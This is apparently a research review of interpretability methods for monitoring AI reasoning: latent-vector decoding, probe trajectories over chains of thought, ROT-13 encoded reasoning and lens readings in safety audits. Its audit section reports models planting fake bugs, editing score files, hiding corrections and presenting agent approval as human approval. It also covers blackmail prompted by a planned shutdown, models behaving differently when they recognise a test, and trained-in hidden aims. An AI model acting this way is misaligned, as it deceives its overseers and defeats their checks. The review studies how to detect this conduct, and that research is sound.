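Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for steps only in the word problems, because a decoded step matters little if the model would have given the same answer without it.

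### Finding steps that are known in advance

A latent vector comes out of the last layer, where the logit lens works best. The lens converts the vector into the word the model would have written at that point.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, "30" ranked first at the second latent vector, "40" at the fifth and "70" at the seventh.

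To check this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent vector and searched backwards from the answer. They counted a solution as found if each step's input numbers appeared before its result. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, they found at least one valid solution for 65% of correct answers, and for 93% if the inputs could also come from the question. The other three models mostly represented results without their inputs. Their rates were 8–17% under the stricter rule and 65–71% under the looser one.

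Ten tokens at each position might be enough to find almost any solution, so they also searched for solutions to other problems. Of five such solutions, the one that matched best appeared only 2–8% of the time. When the model answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24–36% of cases, although a wrong one was more prominent. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to find how much she started with. It correctly calculated 40 but then added it to 100 instead of subtracting it. It answered 140, which also ranked above the correct answer, 60, in the vectors.

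Longer solutions were harder to find. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. Some of these failures come from the search itself, which misses valid solutions that aren't on its list and may miss numbers that take several tokens.

### Finding steps that are not known in advance

This search needs the solution beforehand, which a monitor wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, which they call forward chaining.

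1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at a latent vector and assume that it is the result of a step.
2. List the sums, differences, products and quotients that could produce it from numbers in the question or at earlier vectors.
3. Pick one of these formulas, change a number in the question that it depends on, and work out what the result should now be.
4. Run the model on the changed question and check whether the new result ranks first among whole numbers at the same vector.
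5. Do this three times for each formula, then link the confirmed steps back from the answer.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find that total. The third latent vector in the CODI version of Llama gave 17. That could be 22 − 5, the number of medals Izzy has, or 5 + 22 − 10, which has no meaning in this problem. The table shows how changing the question distinguishes these two possibilities.

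| Change to the question | 22 − 5 should become | 5 + 22 − 10 should become | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 → 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 → 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 → 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The meaningless formula passed the first check but failed the other two. The method then confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 at a later vector and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this on 460 problems in which every number was different and took one token. When the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly, they confirmed a full solution 93% of the time if each step had to pass one of three checks, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The 93% is generous, because a meaningless formula also passed one check in the Ali problem. For wrong answers, the rates were up to 62 percentage points lower. The Coconut version of Llama, a larger model, had rates up to 49 points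 below those of GPT-2.

Unlike a trained probe, the logit lens has no part fitted to arithmetic, so it is less likely to do the addition itself. Changing the question also tests the formula directly, which the search for known solutions can't do.

But the model may not have taken the steps the method confirms, or may have taken them in a different order. In the Ali problem, 39 already ranked first among whole numbers at the second latent vector, before 17 appeared at the third. The method didn't count this early 39 because it had no formula for that number. The model might have calculated 22 + 22 − 5 directly, without using 17.

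The checks also change the question rather than the vector, so they show what a decoded number depends on but not whether the model's answer depends on that number. In separate patching experiments on CODI, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite, Cywiński and colleagues found that the model needs its stored intermediate results. In three-step problems, it stored the first two results at the third and fifth latent vectors.

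### Editing the latent vectors

Chang and colleagues tested use by changing the vectors themselves. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one associated with an answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert all the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
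| Insert the written steps from another problem | 95.0% |

They conclude that the vectors encode steps that can steer the model and carry a plan from one problem to another. The first claim has some support, because small edits to the vectors changed answers. However, those edits changed more than twice as many answers as removing the vectors did, so they partly show what the vectors can be made to do rather than what they normally do. The direction of the edits was also chosen using the right answer, and the table has no random edit of the same size for comparison.

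The evidence for transferring a plan is weak. Inserted vectors almost never changed the answer, while inserted text almost always did. The argument for transfer relies on a second measure, how often the model shifted towards the other problem's answer. This happened in 48.3% of cases for vectors and 30.0% for text. If shifts towards and away from that answer are equally likely by chance, 48.3% is no evidence of transfer.

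They also trained a linear map from latent vectors to the vectors a model has when it writes the same steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. A map that always returned the average written-step vector might also do well, so the gain doesn't show that each latent vector encodes its own step. In a more direct test, which passed the latent vectors through the model's output layer, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

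Finally, they used these findings to improve the models without further training. They tried five kinds of edit on three models, two training methods and four sets of questions. Accuracy rose in all 120 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain was for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, which rose from 50.4% to 52.2% on a standard set of 1,319 word problems, or about 24 more correct answers. The gains are consistent but small, and they don't show that the edits worked by correcting reasoning steps.

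### Looking for steps in Huginn

The evidence for readable arithmetic steps is much weaker in looped models. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the looped model Huginn about 2,000 problems like 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. It got only 19% right. They studied 67 correct cases in which the intermediate value and the answer were different single digits.

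If Huginn works in steps, 6 should rise towards the top of the logit lens before 7. Instead, both rose together in the first few repeats of the core, with 7 ahead. Around the sixth repeat, 6 overtook 7 in most cases. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

The readings also depended heavily on the method used. At the fourth layer of the core, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", but passing the same vector through Huginn's two closing layers first gave a list of digits. At the first layer of the core, the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues therefore compared 6 and 7 only at the layers where each method worked best, and they don't rule out steps that neither method can read.

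More repeats didn't make up for the lack of written steps. On word problems, Huginn's accuracy levelled off at 4.9% without written steps, compared with 24.9% or 38.1% with them, depending on how strictly the answers were scored.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show that a lens can easily miss concepts if it targets the wrong point in the model. They fitted the Jacobian lens to Huginn and to Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times. Their first lens for Ouro targeted the model's final output, as the original lens does, and showed only punctuation in the first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, targeting the end of that loop, and got sensible readings from the second loop onwards. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", these lenses showed "Italy", the bridge entity.

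The reason seems to be that Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore puts its results into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back. A single averaged matrix can't capture both conversions. The plain logit lens matched the model's final prediction up to 92% of the time at the ends of the loops, but only 71% of the time one layer before the end of the last loop.

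Huginn has no such training at each repeat, and a lens works over only about two repeats, although concepts persist through all sixteen. Injection can also mislead, because used alone it would have suggested that Huginn can't report its concepts at all. In 97 attempts, Huginn's report never included a concept that Wang and Reid injected from outside. But when they swapped a concept that Huginn had produced itself, its report changed to match 98% of the time.

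### An unwritten sum in Ouro

It is also unclear how much of the looping is reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues studied eight looped models and found that six of them settled 76–89% of the tokens in an answer after the first pass. Huginn was slower, settling 33% after the first repeat and 90% only after eight to eleven. Most tokens in a written answer are easy to predict, so these averages could hide a few that need every loop. But predictions switched between passes about as often on harder competition problems as on easier problems, which would be surprising if the loops were doing the extra reasoning that harder problems need.

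Shalev Merin found that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on arithmetic word problems, answered without written steps, rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain came with the second loop. That loop also improved results on tasks without arithmetic, so the gain alone doesn't show that Ouro computes intermediate values.

He then applied his minimal-pair protocol to the sticker problems. Maya starts with $a$ stickers, a friend gives her $b$ or takes $b$ away, and she then uses $c$. The unwritten value is $a + b$ if the friend gives stickers and $a - b$ if the friend takes them. He read the activation after Ouro wrote the first digit of its answer and before it wrote the second. The table shows how much of the variation each value explained after he removed copies of the numbers and the answer's digit.

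| Problem | $a + b$ | $a - b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Friend gives stickers | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Friend takes stickers | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The value that fits the problem leads in both rows. The score was 0.63, against a pass mark of 0.30. Also allowing for carrying and borrowing between digits gave a score of 0.57, against a new pass mark of 0.25, but reduced the lead in the first row to 0.1 points. The result was unclear before the answer began.

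Even this narrow success has another explanation. If Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, she is left with 47, and 47 + 13 is 60, the same as 30 + 30. The test therefore can't distinguish an activation that contains $a + b$ from one that combines the finished answer with a copy of $c$.

It is not yet clear whether Ouro uses the value of $a + b$. Replacing the directions for $a + b$ at the end of each of the first three loops changed the next digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Replacing the directions for the answer had the predicted effect in 91% of pairs. The directions for $a - b$, which these problems don't need, had more effect than those for $a + b$.

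A monitor can sometimes be useful without identifying any of the model's reasoning steps. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on looped models' activations predicted whether the answer would be right before the model gave it. The probe scored 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on the model's confidence in its tokens scored 0.515. Such a probe could flag an answer for checking, but it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

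### Whether this applies to ordinary models

The success with Coconut and CODI is probably a poor guide to ordinary large models. Both methods train models on worked solutions, so the latent vectors stand in for steps that people wrote. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say this may be why the vectors are readable, and that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning in their original training. Huginn is such a model, and the logit lens has done poorly on it. An ordinary model has no worked solution to match inside a forward pass, and it never has to turn the intermediate values in its middle layers into words.

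The results for looped models may apply more directly to GPT-6 Astra, if the LessWrong post on it is right to guess that it is looped. It would then matter a great deal whether its developers trained it to predict words after every loop, as Ouro's did, or only after the last one. But the looped models whose internals researchers have examined have at most a few billion parameters.

Forward chaining is easier to transfer than the success rates because it needs only a readout and the ability to rerun the model. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the Jacobian lens showed 21 and then 42 in Claude Opus 4.5. Changing 17 to 18 should change these to 22 and 44. A lens that still showed 21 would be wrong or reading something else. This method takes less work than patching and doesn't disturb the model's activations. It would be harder to use with a concept like "this is a test", because we couldn't calculate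 what the reading should become.

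## Following a concept through a written chain of thought

When a model writes an 800-token chain of thought, an overseer can read 800 forward passes instead of one. The text is a second record of the same reasoning, so the overseer can look for places where the two disagree. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes how a probe that reads the model's belief at every token could show where the belief changes. We could then check whether the written argument changes there too.

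The text also makes the activations harder to interpret. Each written word becomes input to the network, so a probe that detects harm just after the model has written "this could hurt someone" may only be detecting those words. A probe is worth running only if it finds something that a careful reader of the chain would miss.

### From one reading to a curve

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, apply a probe at every token of the prompt and the chain of thought. This gives a curve of a concept's probability over time, which they call a probe trajectory.

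The obvious method is to read each token's activation separately, but the readings then jump by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore pool the tokens. A small network $\phi$ turns each activation $h_i$ into 256 numbers, and the probe keeps the largest value of each number so far:

$$u_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} \phi(h_i), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w \cdot u_t + b)$$

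Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $p_t$ is the probability after token $t$. The full version computes a score at every second layer except the early ones, then applies $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of these scores.

Suppose $\phi$ gives only two numbers, one that rises with signs of harm and one that rises with signs of refusal, and the score is 5 × harm − 5 × refusal − 2.

| Latest text | Harm and refusal here | Largest so far | Probability from this token alone | Pooled probability |
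|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a harmful request | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| "The user wants" | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "this could hurt someone" | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| "Let me think" | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The pooled curve can fall as well as rise, because some numbers lower the probability of harm. But if the model leans towards refusing and then moves away from it, the earlier refusal value of 0.7 stays in the calculation, and only a new peak in the harm number can raise the probability again.

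Chrabąszcz and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On their main test, max-pooling averaged 92.5%, a running average of the activations 91.3%, and the latest token alone 72.0%. The running average and the latest token used the same type of classifier, so the gap between them comes from pooling. Max-pooling used a different type, so its small lead over the running average is harder to interpret.

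In the version they first submitted, averaging had scored close to guessing because of rounding. The averaging classifier subtracts two scores in the thousands that differ by about 1, but the number format they used could only represent values 8 to 16 apart at that size.

The max-pooled probes have 46 to 86 million parameters, which is large for a probe, so they may be able to predict a model's likely behavior from the request alone.

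### Harm that the chain doesn't show

The main experiment predicts whether the model's final response will be harmful, using only the prompt and the chain. It covers seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labelled the chains and the responses.

WildGuard classified the chain as safe and the response as harmful in 3–12% of samples, depending on the model and the data. The model wasn't necessarily hiding anything in these cases. In one example, a user asked for prank call ideas. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain that the ideas should be harmless, then suggested in its response pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help. The chain didn't include the specific idea that WildGuard flagged. Some mismatches may also be WildGuard's errors.

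To use the whole curve, Chrabąszcz and colleagues compute features in six groups:

- summary statistics such as the average and the peak
- the overall trend
- differences between the first, middle and last third of the chain
- the jump where the prompt ends and the chain begins
- how long the curve stays high and how often it crosses its own average
- where the peak falls, and how the chain's values compare with the prompt's

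A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicts the outcome from these features. The baseline is the last point of the same curve.

They trained probes on four collections of conversations and tested each on all four, giving 112 combinations across the seven models. The curve features beat the single point in 89 combinations and did significantly worse in 14. In the 34 combinations where the single point scored below 70%, the curve features always raised the score, by 21.7 points on average. The table shows the results on Aegis, a collection not used to train the probe.

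| Model | Last point only | Curve, forest trained on other data | Curve, forest trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 73.4% | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 86.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.9% | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6% | 81.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0% | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.7% | 80.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.2% | 83.5% | 90.7% |

The two Gemma models had the largest gains. A score of 30.7% is worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked harmful responses below harmless ones. Reversing its ranking would give 69.3% without a curve. For the other five models, the forest trained without Aegis gained less than 5 points on average.

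The comparison also favours the curve because the researchers trained the probe on ready-made conversations inserted into a template, but trained the forest on what the model itself went on to do. When they trained the single-point probe on the model's own behaviour too, it averaged 96.0% on the main test, against 96.4% for the curve. The better labels may therefore explain most of the gain on familiar data. The curve has a more convincing advantage on new data, where retraining a forest on a few thousand curves takes far fewer resources than training a new probe.

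For harm, the most useful features describe where the curve ends, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to the peak. The researchers also tried a small neural network that learns its own features from the curve. It did about as well or slightly worse, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of features.

They also had three language models read each chain and predict whether the response would be harmful. The models scored 66–88%, well below the best probes. But the models received only the chain, while the probes also had activations from the prompt. A reader who knows that the user asked for messages encouraging suicide has a large advantage over one who doesn't, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the activations contain more than the full text.

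The 508 cases where the chain looks safe but the response is harmful matter most, because a text monitor is likely to miss them. At a threshold where 5% of safe responses raised a false alarm, the single point caught 38.4% of these cases and the curve caught 42.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are well above the false-alarm rate, so the probes detect something in these cases, though they miss about six in ten.

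### Inserting a flawed step

If the model's internal stance follows the chain, changing the chain should change the stance. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, using a method they call Concept Walk. Their prompts were requests to a music assistant, some harmless ("a playlist for a dinner party") and some harmful ("a playlist to celebrate fascist history").

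They first looked for a safety direction by taking the average activation for unsafe requests and subtracting the average for matched safe ones. This gave one candidate per layer and token position. They kept only candidates that caused refusals when added and barely affected harmless requests when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress particular output words. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals of unsafe requests.

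Then they averaged the activations over all the tokens in each reasoning step $s$ and measured how closely the average $h_s$ pointed along the safety direction $v$:

$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v)$$

A higher value means the activation looks more like the model's response to an unsafe request. The value started much higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones.

The researchers inserted a fluent but flawed step near the middle of each chain. For the fascist playlist, they inserted an argument that music preferences are subjective, that some people might find controversial songs inspiring, and that the model could therefore create the playlist. The model then wrote the rest of the chain and its answer. The researchers classed the case as hard if the model's decision changed and as easy otherwise.

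In hard cases, such as a request for classic rock, $\alpha_s$ moved away from its original path and stayed away for several steps. The inserted step also changed the decision in the classic rock case. In easy cases, such as a playlist for a bar crawl, $\alpha_s$ moved away briefly and then returned. Li and colleagues conclude that the chain is part of the computation in hard cases but contributes little to it in easy ones.

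The difference between the curves is less informative than it looks, because the way they sorted the cases nearly guarantees it. Cases counted as hard if the model switched between complying and refusing, and they had chosen the direction for its effect on refusal. The curve may also just reflect the text. After the inserted step, the model writes a different argument in a hard case and returns to the original one in an easy case, so its activations would differ in the same way even if they contained nothing beyond the text. The only comparison is with the unaltered chain. Inserting an irrelevant sentence or measuring a random direction would have shown how much any interruption moves the curve.

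An easy case also doesn't show that the chain had no effect on the decision. The model may have decided in the first half of the chain, which the researchers left intact. It may also have corrected the flaw in writing, in which case the later steps contributed to the decision. A stronger test would be to remove the whole chain and check whether the decision stays the same.

Li and colleagues point out that they found the direction with written reasoning switched off, so it may not fit the activations during a chain of thought. Few of their unsafe requests were hard cases, and they studied only one small model.

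### Reasoning written in code

One way to stop a readout from just repeating the text is to make the text unreadable. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They encoded chains that the original model had written for ordinary prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 examples. Its final answers stayed in English.

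The test used 50 questions, one of which asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer it, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. Its chain of thought gives her name as "Fnyyl Evqr", which is "Sally Ride" with each letter shifted 13 places (ROT13). The model named the right person in 73.5% of its chains and the right state in 83.7%.

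Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens as the model spelled out each coded word. In the middle layers, the lens often gave the English translation. It was most accurate around layer 58 of 80 and much less accurate at layer 40. So the model's activations still represent the English word while it writes "Fnyyl".

To recover whole chains without knowing the cipher, the researchers took the lens's top word at each token, dropped repetitions, and had a small language model turn the list into readable English. A larger model graded the result against the true chain. Keeping only the words the lens scored highly improved the grades significantly, while averaging over nine layers hardly helped.

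A language model that rewrites a list of words could invent a plausible chain about astronauts and state capitals. As controls, Fang and Marks had the grader score the raw coded text and chains from unrelated questions. Unrelated chains are a useful baseline because all 50 questions have the same form, so a generic chain about a person and a state would look partly right. This baseline doesn't rule out that the rewriting model filled some gaps with its own knowledge.

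The lens here recovers a word while the model is writing it. This makes hidden text readable, which would be valuable if models ever developed a private code, but it doesn't show that the lens can read a concept the model never writes. Testing that would mean looking for "Sally" in the activations before the model begins to spell her name.

English may also have survived because of how the model learned the cipher. Fang and Marks changed only a small part of the network and trained it on translations of English chains, so the easiest solution may have been to keep reasoning in English and encode at the end. They expect any code that arises by itself to come from reinforcement learning, and such a code might correspond to English less neatly or not at all.

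### Outcomes that are readable after a few words

Researchers can also test how early in the chain a probe can predict whether the final answer will be right. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B work on 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems, then trained linear probes on the activations after the first few tokens of the chain. After four tokens, the AUROC was already 0.84 and the accuracy 0.76.

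Four tokens are barely enough to write "Okay, so the user", so the signal can't come from written reasoning. David takes the signal as evidence that the model assesses its own chances of success early on. A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect how hard the problem is. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one would therefore be right 76.5% of the time, which matches the probe's accuracy and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

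David did examine difficulty by evaluating the probe separately on easy and hard problems. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones, so the probe detects more than which group a problem is in. But problems within a group also vary in difficulty. His other controls were the length of the chain so far and the model's uncertainty about its next word, which together gave an AUROC of at most 0.59. Neither control tests whether the probe is detecting information from the question. To find out, he would have needed to train the same probe on activations from just before the chain began and compare the results.

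David stopped each answer at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. If he counted unfinished answers as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which answers would exceed the limit.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a similarly early signal for maths. Their curve features predicted errors almost as well from the first 5% of the chain as from all of it, whereas predictions of harm improved steadily as the chain went on. The pattern reverses when progress is measured in tokens instead of percentages. Harm predictions stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while maths predictions were still improving at 4,000. Token counts are more useful for a real monitor, because the length of a chain isn't known in advance.

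Their maths results also show that such predictors can generalise poorly to new material. When the researchers trained on six categories of problem from one collection and tested on the seventh, the curve features beat the single point in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. But when they trained on one collection and tested on another, five of the seven models showed no gain. An earlier draft had suggested otherwise, because the researchers had trained and tested the features on parts of the same collection and reported the best of three classifiers.

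### Answers that are available before the model writes them

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer itself, rather than predicting whether it would be right, by cutting chains of thought short and making the model respond at once. They tested three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on problems in 11 languages.

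A cut chain may already contain the answer, in which case the model only has to copy it. To correct for this, they recorded the accuracy $a(r)$ when the model sees a fraction $r$ of the chain, and the share $g(r)$ of those right answers that the visible text already contains. Their score is

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\,dr$$

For example, if accuracy is 0.8 halfway through and a quarter of the right answers already appear in the text, that point contributes 0.6. The table gives results for the largest model on grade-school problems and on problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition.

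| Problems | Average accuracy over all cut-off points | Counting only answers not yet written |
|---|---|---|
| Grade school, English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Grade school, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| AIME, English | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| AIME, Swahili | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On easy problems in English, the model can often give the answer well before its chain of thought reaches it, but on hard problems it almost never can. With no chain of thought, it solved about a fifth of the grade-school problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Some of this success may be due to memory, since the problems come from a public collection and Liu and colleagues found signs of partial memorisation.

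They conclude that the chain mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong even for the easy problems, because accuracy rose steadily as the model saw more of the chain. The correction for written answers also misses chains that stop just short of the answer. A chain that breaks off after "70 − 15 =" doesn't contain 55, but the model has only one subtraction left to do. The score counts this as unwritten reasoning, although most of the reasoning is already in the text.

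Forcing an answer also changes the task, much as asking Claude about line lengths made the lens show a count it had not shown before. A model that answers correctly when interrupted could have worked out the answer because it was interrupted. The result is therefore compatible with that of Kudo and colleagues, whose probes read sub-answers reliably only after the chain had begun.

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the right answer through the layers. It rose in much the same way in all 11 languages, broadly following the English pattern. This fits with Fang and Marks's finding of English words in the model's layers when its chain of thought was written in code.

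### Comparing a probe with a reader of the text

Comparing a probe with a reader that sees only the text is a direct way to test whether the activations add anything. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* compares three predictions of the model's final answer at the same point in the chain: one from a probe, one from forcing the model to answer, and one from another language model that reads only the text so far. If the probe or the forced answer is more accurate than the text reader, the model has information about its answer that the chain doesn't yet reveal. Goodfire calls this difference in accuracy "performativity".

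The same comparison can help check whether phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha!", which suggest that the model has changed its mind, reflect real uncertainty. They probably do if the probe's confidence changes at those words, but they may be filler if it stays level.

This control would help interpret several of the results above. For David's probe, the text reader should receive the problem and the first four tokens of the chain. If it predicted success as well as the probe does, we would not need to suppose that the model assesses its own chances. For the harm probes, the reader should receive the request as well as the chain. Even then, a probe might outperform the reader only because it was better trained, so the reader should also learn from examples of what that model went on to do.

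## Monitoring when the right reading is unknown: safety audits

In a safety audit, often done before a model is released, researchers look for signs that the model deceives people or pursues hidden aims. Nobody has told the model which concept to hold, and no chain of facts determines the correct reading. If a lens shows "fake", the auditor has to work out what the word refers to and whether it affects what the model does next.

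### What the lens showed in audits of Claude

In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens as the model read these emails, before it had written anything. The lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail", on the emails about the affair. It showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation" on the shutdown announcement, and "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution" just before the model began writing.

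These words don't show that the model was planning blackmail. A human reader might think of blackmail too, because the story suggests it. In 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail.

A reading is more useful when it changes the explanation of something the model did. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and an auditing agent returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress. Inside the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Without this reading, an auditor might suspect the model of protecting its developer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda admits that he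 wouldn't have thought of the prompt-injection explanation on first reading. It explains why the model ignored the results, but not why it invented others.

Four more cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | What the J-lens showed |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug, then planted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where it changed course, "fake" on the verb "add" |
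| Edited a score file instead of improving the system's performance | "manipulation" as it typed the false values, "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to do so |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | "hiding" at the tool call, "secret" after the result arrived |
| Had a second agent approve its action, then presented this as human approval | "fake" and "fraud" in the message, "unsafe" as it acted |

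The transcripts show what the model did in each case, and the lens adds some evidence that it knew what it was doing. For example, the lens shows "fake" at the verb "add", which makes it less likely that the model had mistaken the bug it planted for a real one.

Gurnee and colleagues trace the "hiding" reading to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. The reading appeared before the tool had returned the wrong result, so it can't refer to concealing the correction.

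### Suppressing the words for a test

In the blackmail scenario, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether recognising the test kept the model from blackmail, the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", at every position in the middle layers. They ran each of the six versions 30 times.

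| | Unaltered model | Test-related words ablated |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still refused in the large majority of the ablated runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Its good behaviour therefore depended only partly on recognising the test.

Nanda has a less interesting explanation for the 13 cases. Ablating these directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and leaving that sentence out of its written reasoning may be enough to change how it acts. Removing words about being tested from the model's output vocabulary, without touching its middle layers, might have a similar effect.

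Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. That group contains about 52 of the 180 runs (29%). If blackmail were as common in this group as in the ablated runs, we would expect three or four cases, and would see none only about 2% of the time. This supports his expectation, although runs where the model doesn't mention a test may differ from the others in other ways.

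The reported increase is relative to the unaltered model. Ablating 28 unrelated words instead would show how much of the increase comes simply from disturbing the network.

### Models with a hidden aim that researchers put there

A more controlled test is to audit a model whose hidden aim the researchers already know. Marks and colleagues had built such a model for testing auditors. Developers often use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues' model had learned that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain flaws, such as chocolate in any recipe, and that it should seek high scores without telling the user.

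Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens at the start of the model's replies to three kinds of prompt. Some had nothing to do with the aim ("What is 17 times 23?"), some related to one of the flaws (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds. In a model trained without the aim, neither word appeared for any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word, even in the model with the aim.

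Another model, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had also become dishonest in ways that nobody had trained. Its training had three stages. It first learned from invented documents describing ways to cheat, then practised on coding tasks, and finally went through safety training that only partly corrected it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model from each stage 40 ordinary coding requests, such as a request for a function that checks credit card numbers. They began each reply with "I" and read the lens at that word. Words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" were common in the readings at all three stages but almost absent in a version without this training. On prompts that didn't involve code, the lens showed no such signal in any version.

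These experiments test the lens better than the blackmail scenario does because the researchers induced the concepts, so they can count misses and false alarms. In an unscripted audit, nobody can tell whether a reading of "murder" is a hit, a false alarm or just a word associated with the story.

Still, the researchers knew which words to count. In the reward-model case, most of the listed words were ordinary ones such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among them. Comparing the model with an earlier version would make the new words stand out.

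The words are also better evidence of what training left in the model than of what the model is doing now. "Reward" appears even when the model is multiplying 17 by 23, where there is no flaw to add. The deception words appeared after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. Nanda suspects that narrow training of this kind keeps the training topic active in a model all the time. A hidden aim that develops on its own might leave a fainter trace.

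Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether words that training adds to the lens readout affect behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for its reflections. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to summarise progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens readout. Ablating 176 of these words raised the score back to 0.22 but left the untrained model at 0.25, so it is unlikely that the ablation simply causes dishonesty. The evidence from a second set of 100 role-plays is weaker, because the ablation reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

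### Asking a decoder what the model is doing

The J-lens is limited to concepts with their own token. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, avoid this limit by learning a list of concepts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder reduces each activation $a$ to a few of these concepts:

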